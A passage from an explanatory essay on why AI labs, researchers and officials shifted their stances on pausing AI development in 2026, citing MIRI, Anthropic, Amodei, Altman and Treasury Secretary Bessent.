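If people changed their stance because of what they expected others to do, they should have asked for more when rivals or governments seemed willing to act, and promised less when those others seemed unwilling. MIRI's turn to politics fits this explanation because it followed a more serious public response than expected. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to stop promising a unilateral pause also fits, since Anthropic attributed it partly to governments being slow to act. After the July statement, Daniel Kokotajlo revised his published probabilities for how the future might go and became more hopeful.

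Government encouragement can't explain Amodei's September call, though. Four days before he published it, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Bessent added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

Amodei had good reason to expect that Altman, his main competitor, would agree with him in public. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the July statement, and Altman had said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Altman publicly agreed with Amodei the same day.
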